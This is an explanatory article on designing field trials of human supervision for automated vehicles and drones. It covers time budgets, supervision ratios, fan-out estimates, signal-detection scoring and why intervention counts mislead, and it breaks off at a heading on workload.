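# Field trials of human supervision for automated vehicles and drones

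## Who supervises an automated vehicle or drone, and why the arrangement needs testing

Human supervision of automated vehicles makes a person responsible for watching a car, truck or drone that drives or flies itself, and for stepping in when the automation cannot handle a situation. The supervisor may sit behind the steering wheel, at a desk in another state, or at a console showing a dozen aircraft. Authorities often approve an automated vehicle on condition that it has a supervisor. The vehicle's safety then depends partly on the supervisor noticing trouble, understanding it and acting correctly in time. Field trials test whether working supervisors do this with real vehicles.

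Automated vehicles and drones have human supervisors because the automation works only within limits. Developers design each system for particular places, routes, weather, speeds and traffic, known as its operating conditions, and real trips do not always stay within them. Road vehicles are usually classified on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within its operating conditions and must be able to stop safely on its own.

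### The supervisory jobs

The most familiar supervisor is the driver of a car with driver assistance. The driver sees the road through the windscreen and a few symbols on the dashboard, and can brake or steer at any moment. At Level 2 there may be no warning of an obstacle, because the system cannot warn about something it has failed to detect. The driver's ability to prevent harm depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment at which an intervention (any action by which the supervisor changes what the automation is doing) can still prevent harm. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, and a stopped truck comes into view 150 metres ahead, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres. That leaves the driver 86 metres, or just under three seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing and press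 the brake.

A safety driver is paid to do the same job in a test vehicle whose software is still under development. The view and controls are much the same, often with an extra screen that shows what the software has detected, and the driver has no more time to react. But the safety driver is trained, works shifts, and watches a system that its makers expect to make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven autonomous-vehicle companies by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that a vehicle with nobody on board needs far stricter safeguards for its remote staff than one with a human backup at the wheel.

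Remote assistants give driverless vehicles advice or authorisation from a distance, while the vehicles keep driving themselves. The fullest public account of their work is in the companies' letters to Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how this works at the driverless-truck company Aurora. The truck sends a request, a specialist supplies context about something like an unusual road closure, and the truck acts on the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should pull over by itself. Assistants at the robotaxi company Waymo do not watch vehicles continuously either. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves most of its requests before a human replies.

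Remote assistants do not have time to prevent a crash. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a child in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. The remote assistant called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. But an assistant can cause harm by giving a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a case in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice,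 but an on-board check for obstacles offers little protection when the assistant misinterprets the scene.

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a distant person directly steers, brakes or flies the vehicle over a data link. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the person's input enters the vehicle's software, which it divides into sensing, planning and acting. The person is assisting if the input feeds only into sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. Someone using a steering wheel at a desk may therefore still be assisting, because the software could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint about which way to go round an object. Some company descriptions are hard to classify by this criterion. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has a tool,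 so far used only in training, that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Whether that counts as driving depends on where in the software the prompt goes.

A remote driver sees the road through cameras, a fraction of a second late. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of just 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. This helps explain why, according to its letter, Tesla lets remote staff take direct control only as a last resort and at 2 mph or less, and then drive no faster than 10 mph. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say that it lets remote staff drive its vehicles.

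The remote pilot of a drone typically works from a moving map, readings of height, speed and battery charge, and perhaps a camera picture. The pilot can order the aircraft to hold, climb, turn back or land, and can fly some models by hand. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot cannot see the drone and relies entirely on the display and the link. A weak battery may leave the pilot minutes to act, but an approaching aircraft can leave much less time. If a light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 20 are heading straight towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by 70 metres every second. An aeroplane that first appears on the display two kilometres away would therefore reach the drone in about 29 seconds, and the drone needs some of that time to get out of the way.

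One person may also oversee several drones. The supervision ratio, written 1:N, is the number of vehicles that one supervisor oversees at once. Such a supervisor usually sees a map with a list of alerts and gives an aircraft close attention only when something seems wrong with it. The *BVLOS Fact Sheet* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a proposed rule for BVLOS flight in the United States. Larger operators would need a "flight coordinator" to supervise the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and an "operations supervisor" to answer for the operation as a whole. Neither would need a pilot certificate, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026.

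When one person supervises several vehicles, the time budget has to cover waiting as well as acting. If each drone needs help once an hour, at random, and each problem takes a minute on average, a supervisor with 20 drones is busy a third of the time. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait as the handling time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the busy fraction, so the average wait is half a minute. With 40 drones, ρ is two thirds and the average wait is two minutes, four times as long, even though the supervisor is just as skilled.

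### How supervision fails

People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of the problem, in which observers watched for brief, occasional signals and missed more of them over time, with a robust drop after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Within two hours, detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to little more than half in the other two. Those observers had about 30 signals an hour, whereas a safety driver on a good day may have none. Mackworth also found that a break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect, which suggests that an instruction to stay alert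 is a weak main safeguard.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the missed signals. The observer may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stopped looking. A clearer display might help an observer who has trouble distinguishing signals, but would hardly help one who has stopped looking. Proof that somebody is awake also doesn't establish that they are paying attention. Railways have long required drivers to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals, and *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes early research in which drivers learned to do so automatically, even when they had lost track of what was happening around them.

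Overtrust is relying on the automation more than its abilities justify. It develops with experience: a driver whose system has handled the same junction correctly two hundred times may feel safe looking at a phone. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites the Tesla crashes of 2016 and 2018, in which drivers failed to stay attentive despite warnings. Improving the automation can therefore make people worse at supervising it. A trial with newcomers may miss this effect because they have not yet learned to trust the system.

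A supervisor who does respond may have lost situation awareness, the ability to perceive, understand and predict what is happening around the vehicle. A driver who has been thinking about something else has to rebuild it. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of Level 3 driving, lists the steps in taking over: notice the request, interpret it, reorient to the road, choose an action, carry it out and stabilise the vehicle. If a trial measured only reaction time, a driver who grabbed the wheel within a second and swerved into an occupied lane would count as a success.

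Overload means that work arrives faster than the supervisor can do it. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The spike in requests created a backlog, and some late answers added to the congestion. A blackout makes many vehicles need help at once, as would a sudden storm over a fleet of drones, whereas the queueing calculation above assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another.

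Underload is the opposite condition, in which the supervisor has so little to do that alertness sinks. Long stretches of automated driving can make people sleepy through what psychologists call passive fatigue. The takeover study used 20 minutes of monotonous driving for its low-load condition. Supervisors can pass suddenly from underload to overload, for example when an alarm sounds after three quiet hours. Workload is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task takes up, and its average over such a shift would look comfortable despite both extremes.

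### The supervision regime

Whether these weaknesses lead to harm depends heavily on how the fleet operator organises the work. A supervision regime covers who watches the automated vehicles, how many each person watches, and the displays, controls, training, procedures and shift limits they work with. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each question to the remote staff was reasonable, and an assistant with only one car to help could presumably have answered it quickly. The problem came from combining a cautious confirmation rule with a fixed number of staff. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing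 particular cars first, which is difficult if the procedures treat every vehicle as a separate case.

Changing the display or vehicle can change how well the same person performs. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. Hazards could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. When a vest vibrated to indicate where a hazard was, their awareness ratings rose and their workload ratings did not. So a person who passed a test supervising the ground vehicle might not pass with the drone, even using the same screens.

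Existing supervision regimes differ widely. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's letter describes shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The Markey report found average one-way delays between vehicle and assistant ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard for them. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 vehicles, though it is not strictly a supervision ratio, because no assistant has 43 cars to watch. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. A good result from the second hour of a shift, at one delay and one level of demand, is weak evidence about the eleventh hour of a shift elsewhere. Trials therefore need to test each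 regime with its actual screens, staffing and rosters, and to be repeated after a substantial change to any of them.

### What each kind of trial can prove

Companies and authorities use the word "trial" for several activities that produce very different evidence. In a demonstration, the developer shows the system working, usually on a route and day it chooses. This proves that the task is possible but gives almost no evidence of how often the supervisor would fail, since a supervisor who misses one hazard in five will still get through a single-hazard demonstration 80% of the time.

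A pilot operation is a real service on a limited scale. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a US programme of pilot operations that ran from 2017 through 2020. The FAA has since begun another, which will examine drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). Pilot operations show what ordinary work is like, including how often vehicles request help and which procedures staff ignore. They are much weaker evidence about emergencies, which may never occur during the pilot. A clean safety record also does not show whether the supervisor contributed to it. If the automation resolves most of its own difficulties, as Waymo reports, the service could run for months with a supervisor who contributes nothing.

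Simulator studies let experimenters stage emergencies that are rare in practice. They can give every participant the same hazard at the same moment, vary the display, and learn whether the display causes a difference. But the conditions are less realistic. Wang and colleagues recruited postgraduates and research staff aged 24 to 35, and the vehicle reached the hazard zone after roughly ten seconds of automated travel. Participants did not have to take control, and they reported their own awareness. The study is decent evidence that the vest helps people feel better informed, but it cannot establish that a drone supervisor six hours into a shift would notice a hazard and act on it.

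In a controlled field trial, working supervisors oversee real vehicles with their normal equipment on normal shifts, while experimenters stage faults or hazards, called injected events, usually without warning. A backstop, either a second person or an automatic system, keeps everyone safe if the supervisor being tested fails. This is the only one of these methods that can directly measure how often supervisors under a given regime catch a given kind of event in real operation. The measurement holds for events that the experimenters thought to inject and could stage safely, and for operating conditions like those of the trial. A trial that compares regimes, such as supervising one drone and supervising five, can also show how the change affects performance.

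## Stating what the supervisor must be able to do

A field trial can test a claim only if some possible result would contradict it. "A trained supervisor monitors every flight and intervenes as necessary" does not meet that condition. Suppose a drone company tests this claim by staging ten conflicts with crewed aircraft. The supervisor orders the drone down in time in five cases and too late in two, and misses the other three. The backstop prevents any harm. The company can still report that a trained supervisor monitored every flight, intervened seven times and had no collisions. It could have written much the same report if the supervisor had caught all ten conflicts, or none. The three misses do not count against the claim because nobody defined when an intervention was necessary.

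Regulations often leave room for claims like this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the agency's version of SORA, a method for assessing the risk of a proposed drone operation. SORA deliberately uses terms such as "suitable" in its criteria to give applicants and authorities flexibility. That is reasonable for a method that covers many kinds of flight, but somebody has to replace "suitable" with a number before a trial begins. It also helps to write down in advance a result that would make the company withdraw its claim.

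### The hazards left to the supervisor

The numerical requirements for the supervisor come from the hazard analysis, which lists what could cause harm, how often each hazard is likely to arise and what should prevent the harm. For each hazard, the analyst asks what the automation would do if nobody were watching. The analyst counts the supervisor as reducing the risk only if the automation would not cope alone, and must then state how much of the risk the supervisor removes.

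Take a delivery drone that would collide with a crewed aircraft once per million flight hours if neither the automation nor the supervisor did anything. EASA's target is fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours in airspace where aircraft mostly keep themselves apart, and a hundred times fewer where air traffic controllers separate them. To meet the easier target, the operation has to prevent nine collisions in ten. If automatic avoidance prevents half of them, the supervisor must prevent 80% of the rest:

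remaining risk = 1 per million hours × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 1 per ten million hours

The supervisor's credit is therefore 80%, and a trial can test that figure. Regulators often express this as a risk ratio, the risk with a safety measure divided by the risk without it. The supervisor in this example needs a ratio of 0.2 or lower. *Annex D* (2024), the part of SORA on avoiding other aircraft in flight, uses risk ratios to set performance requirements.

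The multiplication is valid only if the 80% applies to the cases that the automation misses, which are likely to be harder than average. Glare or fog that causes the software to miss a hazard may also hide it from a remote assistant who looks through the vehicle's cameras. In the Austin school-bus case, the car's software referred an ambiguous scene to a remote assistant, who misread it too. A trial that stages only obvious hazards would overstate the supervisor's contribution.

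Equipment can also limit the credit. For the second-lowest of SORA's four classes of air risk, Poland's civil aviation authority, ULC, expects an applicant's plan to let the operator detect about half of all aircraft in the surrounding airspace, assuming no failures or errors. If a display shows only half of the aircraft, even a perfect supervisor cannot prevent 80% of collisions, and one who acts correctly on 90% of the aircraft shown prevents about 45%. Anyone claiming a percentage therefore has to state whether it refers to all conflicting aircraft or only to those on the screen.

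Supervisors can also cause harm, for example by ordering a drone to land on a busy road to avoid an aeroplane that would have missed it. The analysis should set a limit on wrong interventions as well as on missed ones, because otherwise a supervisor could pass the trial by landing every drone at the first sign of trouble.

### Working out the time budget

A supervisor's intervention counts only if it comes in time. If a crewed aircraft first becomes detectable 3 km from a drone and the two are closing at 160 knots (about 82 metres per second), they would meet in about 36 seconds. If the drone has to be out of the way before the gap shrinks to 600 metres, that leaves 2.4 km, or about 29 seconds.

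FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives a starting point for estimating the human part of that time. It reproduces US Navy figures for a pilot facing a possible collision, which total 12.5 seconds: 0.1 to see the object, 1 to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4 to choose which way to turn, 0.4 to move the controls, and 2 for the aircraft to respond. Understanding and deciding take up nine of the 12.5 seconds, so a control that is quicker to operate would save very little time.

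A drone supervisor needs extra time for the data link and using a console. The budget below uses the FAA's times for recognition, understanding and decision. The other values are illustrative, and a real trial team would measure them.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The aircraft's position reaches the display | 1 |
| The supervisor notices the new symbol | 5 |
| The supervisor recognises a crewed aircraft | 1 |
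| The supervisor realises that it is on a collision course | 5 |
| The supervisor chooses an action | 4 |
| The supervisor enters the command | 2 |
| The command crosses the link | 1 |
| The drone descends 40 metres at 4 metres per second | 10 |
| **Total** | **29** |

The five seconds for noticing are what remains after the other steps. The FAA's figures leave out noticing because they start with the pilot already looking at the right patch of sky. A supervisor who is helping another drone could easily use up the five seconds before looking at the map. The budget also leaves no time for a second attempt, although SORA's sequence of detect, decide, command and execute ends with a feedback loop in which the supervisor checks that the action worked.

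The last two steps take 11 seconds, so the supervisor has to send the command within 18 seconds of the aircraft coming within 3 km. That becomes the time limit in the claim. If the aircraft only becomes detectable at 2 km, the supervisor has 6 seconds for steps that take 18. Training could not close that gap, so the hazard analysis should give the supervisor no credit for such late detections. The company would need better detection, a faster manoeuvre or automatic avoidance.

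Average times are also too optimistic for a budget like this. If the average times for the steps add up to exactly the budget, the supervisor will be late in roughly half of the encounters. The team should plan for a slow response, such as the time within which 95% of responses are complete. It should also measure the whole sequence together, because a supervisor who is slow to notice may then hurry the decision.

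### Three forms of claim

The most direct claim sets a minimum success rate within a time limit. For the drone above, it might read: "When a crewed aircraft on a collision course appears at 3 km or more, a supervisor of up to six drones, at any hour of an eight-hour shift, sends a suitable avoiding command within 18 seconds on at least 80% of occasions." The company would also have to list the suitable commands before the trial. The 80% comes from the hazard analysis and the 18 seconds from the time budget, so the safety implications of a failed trial are clear. But the claim is only as good as those two numbers, and companies rarely know how often their hazards arise until they have operated for some time. The claim also needs a rule about individuals, because an average of 80% could conceal one supervisor who catches nearly everything and another who catches little more than half.

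A company that cannot justify an absolute target can instead claim that its new arrangement causes no material loss compared with an accepted one. For example, it could claim that supervisors of five drones succeed at most three percentage points less often than supervisors of one. A non-inferiority test checks whether any shortfall is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and the number of events needed depends heavily on that margin. The comparison may still be informative if the staged hazards are somewhat easier than real ones, because that raises the scores under both arrangements.

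A new regime can pass this comparison and still have all the faults of the old one. If supervisors of one drone miss 40% of conflicts, showing that supervisors of five drones miss 42% does not make the operation safe. Small losses can also add up. A company that goes from one drone per supervisor to three, then six, then twelve, each time comparing the new ratio with the previous one and accepting a loss of three percentage points, could lose nine points without failing a test. The company should instead compare each new ratio with the original regime.

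The third form is a maximum safe supervision ratio, such as "one supervisor can safely oversee up to six drones." Companies most want to make this claim because it determines how many staff they need. But it is meaningless until someone defines "safely", which requires one of the other two forms. It also has to hold at every ratio up to the maximum. Passing a trial with six drones does not guarantee passing with two, because supervisors with too little to do may stop paying attention. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* cites earlier research in which performance fell when people were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time.

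### Estimating a ratio with fan-out

Before a trial, a company needs some idea of which ratios are worth testing. The standard estimate is fan-out, which robotics researchers developed for people controlling several robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to restore performance to that level.

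Each vehicle goes through a cycle of neglect time followed by interaction time, and occupies the supervisor only during the second part. The number of vehicles whose interactions fit into one cycle is therefore:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone flies for 99 minutes on average before it needs a minute of help, the formula gives 99/1 + 1, or 100 drones.

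A supervisor with 100 such drones would be busy every minute of the shift. The formula works only if each drone needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real requests come irregularly. According to the queueing formula in the previous section, the average wait then grows without limit as the share of time the supervisor is busy approaches 100%. Supervision therefore breaks down at the fan-out, and a safe number of drones per supervisor has to be well below it.

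In a NASA study, Saephan and Sadler modelled one pilot making air traffic control radio calls for between four and twelve air taxis. They took call lengths from an earlier experiment with 12 pilots and simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft.

| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait before a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
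| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Each aircraft takes up about 7% of the pilot's time, so the fan-out formula would allow 14 or 15 aircraft per pilot. But with 12, the average wait is already nearly a minute, and in one simulated session the pilot worked for eleven and a half minutes without a pause. These figures are optimistic because the model includes only radio calls and allows no time for switching between aircraft.

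Waiting in a queue may not be the largest problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They then had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones through 30-minute missions that required either seven or thirteen changes of plan. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the person had not noticed the problem. Including these waits reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the automation supported the participants.

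Unnoticed problems reduced capacity most when a display predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The reduction was smallest, but still more than a third, when the automation acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. The study had only three participants for each type of automation, none had flown drones operationally, and the missions ran several times faster than real time, so the exact delays should not be applied to a delivery service. The finding that inattention reduces capacity more than queueing does is more credible, since it fits what is known about vigilance. In the earlier example, if problems go unnoticed for four minutes on average, fan-out falls from 100 drones to 99/5 + 1, or about 21.

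The inputs are also difficult to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what is happening to it. Neglect time also depends on the person, because someone who distrusts a robot will step in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can actually run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models, which do not make this distinction, both overestimated how many robots people managed. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the usual formula leaves out false alarms, which take up the supervisor's time without helping any vehicle.

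Saephan and Sadler report a NASA working group's suggestion that workload depends on the number of exceptions requiring a person, rather than on the number of aircraft, so the number of vehicles may not be the right thing to limit. Twenty drones on a quiet rural route might be easier to supervise than five over a city with constant helicopter traffic. A claimed ratio of vehicles to supervisors should therefore include a maximum rate of requests or alerts, and the approval should lapse if the real service exceeds that rate.

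Fan-out is also a poor guide to urgent hazards because it is based on averages. A supervisor who answers most requests within five seconds and a few after three minutes may have an acceptable average response time, but one of the delayed requests could be about the approaching aeroplane.

### When several drones need help at once

For urgent hazards, it matters how often a second drone needs help while the supervisor is busy with the first. If each of N drones needs attention a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the probability that two or more need it at a given moment is one minus the probability that none does and the probability that exactly one does:

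P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

With p at 1%, the result is about 0.15% for six drones and 1.7% for twenty. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 42 seconds of overlap with six drones and eight minutes with twenty. The overlap grows much faster than the fleet because it depends on the number of pairs, which rises from 15 with six drones to 190 with twenty.

Those percentages apply to a randomly chosen moment, but the trial is about the moment when a drone runs into trouble. At that moment, the chance that at least one of the other drones already needs attention is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, with six drones, and 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%, with twenty. If the supervisor cannot break off from the first task in time, even somebody who never makes a mistake will succeed in at most 83% of emergencies with twenty drones. If the hazard analysis assumes an 80% success rate,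 that leaves almost no allowance for human error. The true maximum would be somewhat lower than 83%, because a drone that has to wait needs attention for longer.

All of this assumes that the drones get into difficulty independently. They don't in a storm, or when jamming or interference blocks satellite navigation across the area, because every drone that relies on the signal then loses its position at the same time. If the drones were independent, the probability that six would all need help at once would be 0.01^6, or one in a trillion. The real probability is roughly that of the storm or the interference. If each drone then needs a minute of the supervisor's time, the last of six waits five minutes and the last of 20 waits 19 minutes, when its battery may already be empty.

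A shared cause can also damage the supervisor's own tools, as happened to Waymo in the San Francisco blackout. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, so the cars became harder to reach just as more of them needed help. Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment and found that they worked during smaller outages. They would probably have passed a trial with a small fleet and a few dark junctions. Waymo responded largely by reducing the demand on staff, giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

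Research offers little help in predicting such cases. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review of about 100 papers for the FAA, found few studies of how people control several drones across the different phases of flight. The team planned to begin with models in which each drone performs an independent task, such as a delivery. This is a sensible start for routine work, but it omits the emergencies most likely to overwhelm a supervisor. EASA recommends examining failures with a common cause when several drones fly relative to one another, as in a light show. The same reasoning applies to delivery drones that share a navigation signal, a mobile network and the same weather.

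Each common cause therefore needs its own claim, separate from the ordinary success rate. After the blackout, Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". For a supervisor of twenty delivery drones, a testable claim might be that within 60 seconds of losing satellite navigation across the whole area, every drone is holding safely or descending to a clear landing place, and the supervisor has needed to give no more than two commands. A paper check, without a test flight, would show that a procedure requiring twenty separate one-minute conversations could not meet that claim.

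## What to measure

To test the claim that the drone supervisor gives a suitable command within 18 seconds on at least 80% of occasions, a trial mainly has to record when each hazard appeared, when the supervisor acted and whether the action was suitable. Many studies of supervision collect questionnaires or heart rates instead, because these are much easier to obtain than responses to staged emergencies. Such data can help explain a failure, but the further a measure is from actual harm, the more assumptions the team must make to conclude from a good score that the operation is safe.

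### Outcomes

The most direct measures of safety are collisions, losses of separation (two aircraft passing closer than the permitted minimum) and departures from the area where the vehicle may operate. A trial team can learn very little from these measures alone. If an unsupervised drone would collide once per million flight hours, the chance of a collision in a 1,000-hour trial is about one in a thousand, even if the supervisor does nothing. Staged conflicts are more frequent, but the backstop intervenes before the encounter ends, so the team can't observe how it would have ended without the intervention.

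The team can fill this gap by replaying the encounter in simulation from the moment the backstop acted. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, used a similar method with a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. They stopped each run as soon as the human supervisor gave the robot a new waypoint, then simulated how much ground it would cover with and without that help. In one of the four tunnel maps, the robot did better alone. If they had recorded only what happened after each intervention, they would have credited the supervisors with progress the robot would have made anyway.

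Outcomes also depend on luck. A supervisor who sleeps through a conflict gets a good outcome if the other aircraft happens to turn away, and even a perfect response may not prevent a bad outcome if the aircraft appears very late. The main measure must therefore be what the supervisor did about each hazard.

### Scoring each intervention

For every staged hazard, the team records whether the supervisor noticed it, what the supervisor did, and when. Response time is the easiest of these to log, but it can be badly misleading without the others. In the Austin school-bus case, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered the car's question incorrectly, but a log of response times would show a request successfully closed. According to the NTSB, another car had already driven past the bus before the answer came, and six vehicles passed it in all. Reviewers should judge correctness against the real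 scene, but they also need a recording of what was on the supervisor's screen, because an error made with a clear picture calls for a different remedy than one made with a blurred picture.

Average response times also leave out missed hazards, which have no response time. Suppose one supervisor answers five staged conflicts in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 17 seconds. Another answers three of them in 6, 7 and 8 seconds and misses two. The second supervisor's average is 7 seconds, about half the first's, but only the first met the 18-second limit every time. Measuring the share of all hazards handled correctly within the limit avoids this problem.

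Each step between the hazard's appearance and the vehicle's response is worth timing separately, because this shows where delays occur. A log can record when the hazard became detectable, when it reached the display, when the supervisor first looked at or acknowledged it, when the console sent the command and when the vehicle responded. It cannot record when the supervisor understood the danger, which happens at some point between the first look and the command.

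### Two supervisors with the same hit rate

A trial has to include harmless encounters as well as dangerous ones to show which supervisors intervene needlessly. The results then fall into the four categories of signal detection theory: hits (hazards acted on), misses (hazards not acted on), false alarms (needless interventions) and correct rejections (harmless encounters left alone).

Imagine that two drone supervisors each face 20 real conflicts and 200 encounters in which the other aircraft would have passed safely:

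| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 16 |
| Misses | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 4 | 60 |
| Correct rejections | 196 | 140 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 30% |

Both meet the 80% requirement, but B interferes with nearly a third of harmless encounters. The standard measure of how well someone tells hazards from harmless events is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

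Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A's d′ is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and B's is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. B reaches the same hit rate only by intervening much more readily. If B became as cautious as A, with false alarms in 2% of harmless encounters, the bell-curve model predicts that B would catch only about 25% of real conflicts.

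Real conflicts are much rarer in service than in a trial. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 encounters are real. Each supervisor would prevent eight collisions, but A would order about 200 needless descents and B about 3,000. If one needless descent in a thousand injured someone on the ground, B would cause three injuries in every 10,000 encounters and A would cause one in every 50,000.

If the harmless encounters are all obviously harmless, even a poor supervisor will score well on discrimination. The trial's hit rates may also be too high for both supervisors, because one encounter in eleven is real and people report doubtful signals more readily when they expect real ones. Some kinds of supervision, such as watching a car drive down an empty motorway, have no countable harmless encounters. The team can then report needless interventions per hour, but it cannot calculate d′ without a count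 of correct rejections.

Deciding which interventions were needless takes care. In the tunnel study, an experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, then said it might have corrected itself given more time. Replaying the encounter without the intervention can settle many such cases. For the rest, reviewers should apply criteria written before the trial, without knowing which supervisor or regime they are scoring.

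### Why intervention counts mislead

California's experience shows what happens when a count of interventions stands in for all of this. The state required companies testing autonomous vehicles to record disengagements, which the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined as deactivations of the autonomous mode after the technology failed or when safe operation required it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). With that much driving, miles per disengagement looks like a solid statistic.

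The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose two safety drivers each cover 10,000 miles in identical cars, and each meets ten situations that require a takeover. The first driver takes over in all ten and makes ten more takeovers as a precaution, for an average of one every 500 miles. The second takes over in only five, an average of one every 2,000 miles, and avoids a crash in the other five by luck. The car with the worse supervisor therefore appears to be four times better. Companies can also lower the number of takeovers by driving on easier roads.

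California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department removed the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the regulation's own definition. Given that discrepancy, companies may well have differed about what to count too. Under the new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, companies report system failures instead. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the state will also collect data on immobilised vehicles and hard-braking events.

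This count is a better record of how the technology behaves, but the team can learn little about supervision from it, because it includes a system failure only if a test driver takes over in response. A failure that the driver never noticed would appear in the record only if it led to something else, such as hard braking or a crash. A count of interventions helps measure the supervisor's performance only if the team also knows how many interventions were needed, which is the main reason for staging hazards.

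### Workload

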